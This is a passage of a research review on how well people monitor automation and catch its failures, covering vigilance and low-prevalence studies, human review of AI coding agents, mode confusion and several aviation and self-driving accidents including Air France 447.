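Newer evidence on learning is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to ask for its help, and then without it again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking, but participants still chose whether to ask, and the weaker ones may have asked more.

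*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two major programming contests, the ICPC and the IOI. This is also a correlation, and it fits the idea that serious competitors use AI to support their practice while others use it to avoid practising.

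AI may even help trainee doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. Six is very few, but the result is plausible, because a tool that points at a growth shows trainees what to look for while they still have to guide the camera and examine the bowel. A tool that writes the code can leave the learner with nothing to practice.

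Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who use AI agents may never develop the skills needed to take over when an agent fails. The programming experiment makes this credible for people who delegate everything. But the learning studies tested people with quizzes, puzzles, contests and routine examinations, and none put a learner in charge of a failing system. Data from everyday use cannot yet supply that evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover AI use at full scale but do not show what users are learning, while controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale.

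## Why people miss the failures of reliable machines

Even a perfectly skilled human backup is no use if they don't notice the failure. Psychologists have found three reasons why people overlook failures. Attention fades the longer someone watches, people with other work to do check a machine less once its behaviour seems settled, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Writers on automation often call all three effects complacency, but each comes from different experiments, only some of which concern a machine's reliability.

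### Attention that fades with time

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch for long periods. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and report any double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, shows similar declines in data from three laboratories, where about 30 signals appeared each hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

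Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes prevented most of the decline.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some experiments suggest that watchers become less able to tell a signal from the background, and others that they demand more evidence before reporting one. Watchers may also look away or start thinking about something else. When they do, they report fewer real signals and fewer false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes.

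None of this depends on how reliable the machine is, since a person watching an unreliable one for two hours would also tire. The laboratory signals were far more frequent than the failures of most working automation.

### Complacency and a machine's record

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the experiment that people usually cite on complacency. Forty people ran a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught about 88% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For the others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

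After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four fifths for people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. So this effect differs from the one Mackworth found, in which volunteers got worse even though monitoring was their only task.

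The result supports the popular theory less strongly than its reputation suggests. The experiment mainly compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose routine missed almost half the malfunctions. It therefore shows that people stop checking a machine that behaves consistently, not necessarily that they check less as the machine gets better. Even the more reliable routine missed about one malfunction in eight. People may well check a program as dependable as the one at Swanwick even less, but the experiment tested nothing close to that level of reliability.

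The word "complacency" implies that the operator is at fault. But someone with three tasks who neglects the automated one may be putting attention where it does the most good. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that this leads operators to miss more failures, but the choice could still be right if the other tasks matter more.

### Targets that seldom appear

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. They varied how often a target appeared without making the targets harder to see. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

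Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This is some of the best evidence because the images were identical and the readers were professionals. However, the readers in the later session knew it was a study, which may also have made them more careful.

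*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more willing to answer "absent" when targets were rare, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. Professionals showed the same shift as novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because they came to expect no target after a long run of correct "absent" answers. Operators in real jobs seldom get such prompt feedback, so many laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published.

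Mind wandering may be a simpler explanation for people's readiness to say "absent". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. But they could not randomly assign people to daydream, and someone struggling to concentrate might have missed more targets anyway. Another explanation is haste. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes evidence that people fall into a rhythm of pressing the "absent" key and sometimes press it before they have finished looking.

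These experiments are closer than Mackworth's to backing up a reliable machine, because they vary how often there is something to find. They can also test whether poor monitoring could cancel out the benefit of better automation. The number of missed failures is the number of failures multiplied by the share that people miss. In Wolfe's experiment, 1,000 bags at the higher rate would contain 500 targets, and people would miss 35 of them. At the lower rate, 1,000 bags would contain 10 targets, and people would miss 3. People became four times as likely to miss a target, but there were so few targets that the number of misses fell by more than 90%.

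There is also a limit to how much inattention can raise the miss rate. An operator who starts by missing 7% of failures can get at most about 14 times worse, which would mean missing all of them. If automation makes failures 20 times rarer, fewer will go unnoticed than before, even if the operator stops looking altogether. Inattention alone is therefore unlikely to increase the number of severe failures when automation makes a system much more reliable. It can still increase the share of failures that are severe, because the operator misses a larger fraction of those that remain. It can also make a failure more severe by letting it run longer.

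### Does more automation make failures worse?

A related theory, which its supporters call the lumberjack effect, concerns how much of the job the machine does rather than how reliably it does it. The name comes from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. According to the theory, as automation does more, performance improves and workload falls while everything works, but performance is worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the theory in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

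The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given step or also took over later steps. The steps, in order, are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The meta-analysis then calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

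The average was +0.51 for routine performance, based on 16 experiments. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, based on nine experiments, five of which showed a decline. People also tended to be less aware of the situation with more automation, although two experiments found the opposite.

The pattern looked much stronger in experiments that compared a system that only interpreted information with one that also chose an action, with averages of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This suggests that designers could let the machine diagnose the problem and leave the decision to the person. But the −0.90 appears to come from just two experiments, which shared several researchers.

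The ranking method also records only whether one system did significantly better than another, not by how much, so an average of −0.34 could mean that people handled a breakdown slightly worse or far worse. Most of the participants were students, who had little time to learn the task.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) described losing faith in this kind of modelling after four studies with control-room simulators. They have also argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, which would make it unwise to use results from a laboratory game to predict what happens in a power station.

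Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Trained operators used a computer system that helped them follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, both without automation and with three increasing degrees of it. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than crews with less, and they had better awareness of the situation by the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

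Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation had kept working when a valve failed. The theory concerns cases where the support system itself stops or gives wrong advice, and a working assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values, which they also needed. With eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference. The operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, as the theory predicts.

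The objection about the valve seems decisive as far as the theory goes. But many emergencies in a real plant begin with a broken valve or pump while the automation is still working, and the simulator result suggests that more automation need not hurt there. A designer who wants to reduce total harm has to count both those emergencies and the ones in which the automation fails. The laboratory evidence makes it likely that people handle automation failures worse, but it doesn't show how much worse experienced crews would be. Neither side varied how often the automation failed, so their evidence can't show whether failures become more severe as they become rarer.

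### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

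The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car sounded an alert and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

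The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The Board found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its inadequate measures against complacency among the contributing causes. Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one some months before the crash. It recorded video of its operators but rarely looked at it.

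The case does not fit any one laboratory effect neatly, but it most closely matches the group in the 1993 experiment whose automation was consistently mediocre. Those people had other tasks that drew them away from monitoring, as the phone did in Tempe. The system had been driving for only 19 minutes, which is early for a serious decline in vigilance, and it had not earned much trust. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes in automated mode in the previous 18 months, although in most of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

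Uber's design left this operator with the kind of emergency that people handle worst. She had nothing to do on an ordinary drive, then about five seconds to notice a pedestrian in the dark, realize that the software was not going to brake, and brake herself. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that this braking would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of automatic response for fast failures.

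### Overseeing AI agents

A programmer who uses an AI agent has more time than a driver, and can reread or test the work before accepting it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use this opportunity. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the check. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

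People readily identified the visible failures, which a comment pointed out, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these misses came from doing nothing, as the breakdown of the silent-defect tasks shows.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
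|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its work would reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance would not be zero. The hard part was thinking of that test. This is closer to Bainbridge's point that a monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and is a different problem from inattention. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these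 groups had only six and seven people.

People fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted.

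One result does resemble complacency. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and it would be surprising if a single success undid the effect of a visible failure so completely. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The agent in the experiment was very unreliable. For every participant, four of the six tasks began with defective code, and people still missed most of the silent defects. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would miss a larger share if defects were rarer, but this study can't confirm that because it did not vary the agent's reliability.

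Many AI agents ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

In a 2026 article on the automatic approval mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. That rate could be exactly right if 93% of the requests were harmless, so judging whether users are complacent would require knowing how many of the harmful requests they accept.

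Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. If experience simply made people complacent, they would interrupt less. Anthropic interprets the result to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when needed. That may be a better use of attention, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many failures went unnoticed, and those matter most here. Users also chose their own settings, and those who stayed for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

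A direct test would give people agents that differ only in how often they fail, and compare the share of failures people catch. It would need many tasks. The 36 programmers completed 216 tasks, and if the agent had made a silent error in 1% of them, the researchers would have had about two errors to study. At that rate, they would have needed about 7,100 tasks to collect the 71 errors they actually had. Companies that run coding agents have records of far more tasks than that, but Anthropic's published rates do not separate the mistakes that users approved from the sound work.

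## Mode confusion: when the operator misreads what the automation is doing

An operator who is in practice and paying attention can still misunderstand the automation. Most automated systems have several modes, settings that determine how the machine responds to an input. When a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, the car slows down if cruise control is off but holds its speed if it is on. A driver who forgets that cruise control is on and lifts a foot to slow down has made a mode error. The error comes from mode confusion, in which the operator thinks the automation is in one state, or following one rule, when it is in another.

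A simple machine changes mode only when someone changes it, but an autopilot also changes mode without operator input, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or is about to leave its safe range of speeds. Researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Wiener found that pilots in computerized cockpits most often asked "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

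Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that such machines also make it easier to go wrong by doing nothing. With a word processor, losing track of the mode does no harm until the user types something. An autopilot keeps acting without further input, so a pilot who is mistaken about the mode may fail to intervene.

### What airline pilots knew about their autopilots

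Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. They began with a survey, and the ratings were broadly similar to those Wiener had collected from Boeing 757 pilots. Wiener had found that about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the 757 were still sometimes surprised by its automation, and that about 20% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods also asked pilots to describe surprises they had experienced.

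Of the 887 pilots approached for the survey, 135 replied. Their answers included 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. In the most common case, a pilot had set the autopilot to climb or descend at a fixed rate that was too high to hold a safe speed. The autopilot then switched to a mode that protected the speed, and the rate of climb or descent changed sharply. Pilots with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

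Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, and finally tested 20 pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and the other six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about what the system would do next.

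| What the pilot knew or would do | Pilots out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Would disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Expected both of the main mode labels that appear during takeoff | 5 |
| Knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Knew no way to leave it | 7 |

The takeoff question had the most dangerous wrong answer. Below 64 knots, this autothrottle pushes the engines towards takeoff thrust. If a pilot tries to stop by pulling the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it moves them forward again. One of the four pilots who answered correctly did so only because he thought disconnecting it was standard procedure. But the pilots were describing what they would do, and some might have reacted correctly when they felt the levers move. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case.

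Experience helped with some errors. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without switching on a mode that would pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped less in rare situations, because a pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes and never discover what they have misunderstood. One pilot told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." Mode confusion is therefore likely to happen mostly in unusual and urgent situations, which would raise the share of failures that are severe even if pilots seldom become confused.

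### Two state diagrams

Computer scientists can describe these surprises more exactly with state diagrams, which list the states a machine can be in and show which state each input leads to. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, draws one diagram for the machine and another for the operator's mental model of it. Both start in the same state and receive the same inputs. If an input leads the two diagrams to states that don't match, the operator will be surprised.

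On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, for example, pilots set the autopilot's descent with one dial and used a separate button to choose what the number meant. The window showed a descent of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" in path-angle mode, and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33" in vertical-speed mode. A crew that meant to change from vertical speed to path angle, but forgot the button or failed to press it properly, could intend a 3.3-degree descent and instead set one of 3,300 feet per minute.

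| Event | What the autopilot does | What the crew believes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the descent | Is in vertical-speed mode | It is in vertical-speed mode |
| The crew intends to change mode | Stays in vertical-speed mode | It is now in path-angle mode |
| The captain sets the dial to 33 | Descends at 3,300 feet per minute | It is descending at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute |

The crew understands the system correctly throughout. The two diagrams first differ at the second step because of a slip, but the aircraft is still flying level, so the crew can't detect the slip from its movement. The aircraft begins to descend at the third step, about four times as fast as the crew intends.

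This is probably what happened to Air Inter flight 148 on the night of 20 January 1992. The A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud when it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022), a chapter of the official findings posted by the FAA, gives the rate of descent as 3,300 feet per minute, where the published approach called for about 800. Investigators could not rule out a faulty button or a fault that corrupted the chosen value. The FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, reports that they considered such a malfunction very improbable and a crew mistake quite probable.

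The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) explains why the mistake was easy to make and hard to notice. The mode button was some distance from the dial, and an identical button with a different function was next to the dial. In the window, the number was three times as large as the letters identifying the mode. The pilots' main flight display also named the active mode and drew a box around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot had to look almost directly at the label to read it. The display did not show the chosen rate or angle.

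Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. They had planned a different approach. After air traffic control cleared them for this one, they had to turn, slow down, lower the wheels and start descending almost at once. They concentrated on lining up with the runway. Twenty-eight seconds before the crash, the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was going too fast. The excess speed was a sign of the steep descent, but he did not look for its cause.

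The diagrams can also differ because the operator has misunderstood how the machine works. Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that height, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode, which also cancelled the instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of that mode, leaving it with no instruction to stop. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

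A pilot might plausibly assume that an instruction to stop at 5,000 feet remains in force until the aircraft gets there or the pilot cancels it. Rushby wrote this mental model and a simplified autopilot as two state diagrams and had a program search every possible sequence of inputs. It found the captain's surprise in 0.24 seconds. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at MIT, and Everett Palmer of NASA had already found the same problem by hand, by looking for mode changes that happen without operator input. When Rushby added their proposed repair to his model, the program found a new surprise, in which holding the current altitude for a while would cancel the instruction to stop at the higher one.

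A search of this kind can find surprises that test pilots never run into, but someone must first guess what operators believe. It also represents attention and memory only crudely, if at all. It can therefore show that a surprise is possible, but not how many crews will encounter it or how many will recover.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the plane's loss of speed to a mode change that the crew had caused without realizing it.

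The aircraft was too high, and the captain at the controls, who was still training on the 777, chose an autopilot mode he expected to bring it down faster. But the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that combination of modes, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle on hold, so it stopped controlling the speed. The captain believed the autothrottle would add power if the aircraft became too slow. The speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103.

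The crew could have noticed the difference from the word "HOLD" on the mode display, the falling airspeed, or the levers sitting at idle. A low-speed warning sounded about 11 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to build enough thrust. The Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor the airspeed. It also found that the complexity of the automation, and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, had made a mode error more likely.

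A similar accident had happened 23 years earlier, in 1990, when an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its automation entered a mode that left the engines at idle. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots could enter that mode in at least three ways. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target, and they think this pilot did so without realizing how close he was. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, which was again too late.

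### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are poor examples of mode confusion, though people sometimes cite them as such. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing had added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s at steep angles to the airflow. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure that angle.

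On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. MCAS therefore acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall. Each time the captain countered it with the trim switch on his control column, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times.

The crew knew that they had a control problem and unreliable instruments, but they didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. In Rushby's terms, the function was missing from their diagram. The wheels beside their seats turned whenever the tail moved, so they could see that something was moving it, but not what or why. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have pointed to the cause. Boeing had intended the warning to work on every MAX, but because of a software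 error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to stop it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand to bring the nose up. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and the false sensor reading. US and French investigators objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce thrust.

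The Lion Air crew lacked information that they could not have got from watching a mode display, and the Ethiopian crew had at least partly identified the problem but could not fix it. In both cases the automation was also acting on incorrect information about the aircraft, whereas the autopilots at Strasbourg and San Francisco worked as they were set. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, had warned that many accidents blamed on operators are better described as the result of flawed design, and this applies most strongly to the MAX.

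### Why crews usually catch these errors

Mode errors are much more common than accidents involving them. A working group on flight-deck automation told the FAA in 2013 that pilots still often had trouble selecting modes, noticing which was active and understanding what each did. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper from around the time of the Strasbourg crash, counted only four recent airline accidents that involved mode problems. Most errors end like the one in the MD-88 simulator, where the aircraft overshot by 500 feet, an alarm sounded and the captain levelled off.

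The French investigators found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, in which crews had probably made the same mistake as the Air Inter crew. Neither the manufacturer nor the certifying authorities knew of them. Some crews who confused the modes realized it only when they saw the ground or a ground-proximity warning sounded. The Air Inter crew was flying at night in cloud, and their aircraft had no such warning system. The airline had tried early versions in 1976 and 1977 but decided not to fit them because they gave too many false alarms. The aircraft hit the mountain about 45 seconds after starting its descent.

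A mode error thus becomes a disaster when the aircraft runs out of height or speed before an independent source alerts the crew to their mistake. Sometimes that source is another person. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the tail's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta.

The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators also criticised the A320's certification. Test crews had judged that pilots would easily detect a fault that made the autopilot follow the wrong rate of descent, so the authorities classed its consequences as minor, except very close to the ground. The investigators objected that pilots might not notice such a fault, and that it would then probably destroy the aircraft.

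By their figures, the fault had occurred in service about once per million flight hours, while the rules allowed a catastrophic failure no more than once per billion. To meet that limit, crews would have to catch all but one in a thousand of these faults. A crew that chooses the wrong mode by mistake has only the same instruments to reveal the error, and may be less likely to check them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had made a similar assumption about MCAS. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots responding quickly and correctly if MCAS activated by mistake, but it did not fully consider the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. People who approve a design can class a severe failure as a minor one if they assume that the human backup will always work.

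Drivers of partly automated cars can make the same kind of error with less time to recover. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autosteer feature, which steers within a lane while the driver supervises. One risk listed in the recall was that drivers might not realize the feature had switched off or had never been on. At 70 miles per hour, a car that nobody is steering travels about 100 feet each second.

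## Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had disconnected at night, in cloud, after the airspeed readings became unreliable. The two pilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand while working out what was wrong. They had never been taught some of the skills they lacked, although people often cite the crash as proof that automation has made pilots forget how to fly.

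A search team recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in May 2011, almost two years after the crash. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### Stalls and control laws

A wing produces lift because it meets the oncoming air at an angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift, but only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the wing stalls, lift falls, and the aircraft sinks. Lowering the nose ends the stall by reducing the angle, but the aircraft loses height.

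The angle of attack depends on the direction the aircraft is moving as well as where its nose points. At one stage flight 447's nose was no more than 15 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft was falling so steeply that its angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. The A330's instruments did not show the pilots the angle of attack. At high altitude, an A330 at cruising speed is only about 1.5 degrees, or 40 knots, from its stall warning.

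A330 pilots steer with sidesticks, which send signals to computers that move the control surfaces. The rules for turning signals into movements are called a control law. Under normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back. If the aircraft's three airspeed measurements disagree too much, or the speed reading drops too fast, the computers switch to alternate law, which has a stall warning but no stall protection. Losing reliable airspeed readings can therefore both disconnect the autopilot and make it possible for the pilots to stall the aircraft.

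### From cruise to stall

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:00 Universal Time. The copilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on the A330 and the related A340. The other copilot was 37 and had more than twice as many flying hours. They were crossing the belt of storms near the equator, in light turbulence, and had just turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

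Airliners measure airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably collected in the A330's three probes faster than the heaters could clear them. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight control law changed to alternate. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

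The aircraft was still flying normally. In a BEA simulation with no input on the stick, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch and height changed little. The copilot took control, moved the stick almost from stop to stop to correct a roll, and pulled back at the same time. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. His colleague noticed that they had "lost the speeds", saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

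The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot set full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly normally, less than a minute after the disconnection. It peaked at about 38,000 feet, then began to fall.

By then the probes were clearing. The left-hand speed reading was correct again after half a minute. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three readings agreed and the original fault was over, but the aircraft was stalled.

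The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned at about the time it stopped, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012), a summary of the investigation, quotes the BEA's finding that the crew never mentioned the warning or the shaking they had probably felt. None of the three pilots recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still 16 degrees up.

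### Why the stall warning stopped

The A330's angle-of-attack sensors need a strong enough airflow to give a valid reading. To prevent false alarms, its designers made the computers reject the angle readings whenever all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, and without a valid angle the computers give no stall warning.

During flight 447's deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and were treated as invalid, so the stall warning stopped even though the danger had grown. About half a minute later, the copilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the warning restarted. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall and that raising it would end the stall.

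We can't tell whether any of the pilots drew that conclusion. The misleading silence can't explain how they got into the stall, because the warning had worked correctly for 54 seconds before it stopped. At most, the silence deprived them of a late chance to recover, which the BEA thought only "an extremely purposeful crew" with a good understanding of the situation might have taken.

### The crews who survived the same fault

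The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The cases came from five airlines, and four of the cases were from Air France.

| What happened | Cases out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| The stall warning sounded | 9 |
| The crew deliberately descended | 5 |
| The crew did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed | 4 |
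| There was evidence that the crew applied the procedure for it | 0 |
| The aircraft left its flight envelope | 0 |

Under the procedure, pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft safe whatever the speed display shows. Its French name refers to "doubtful" airspeed, and some crews told investigators that they hadn't used the procedure because they had no doubt that the readings were wrong. Others had so many warnings that they struggled to choose a procedure.

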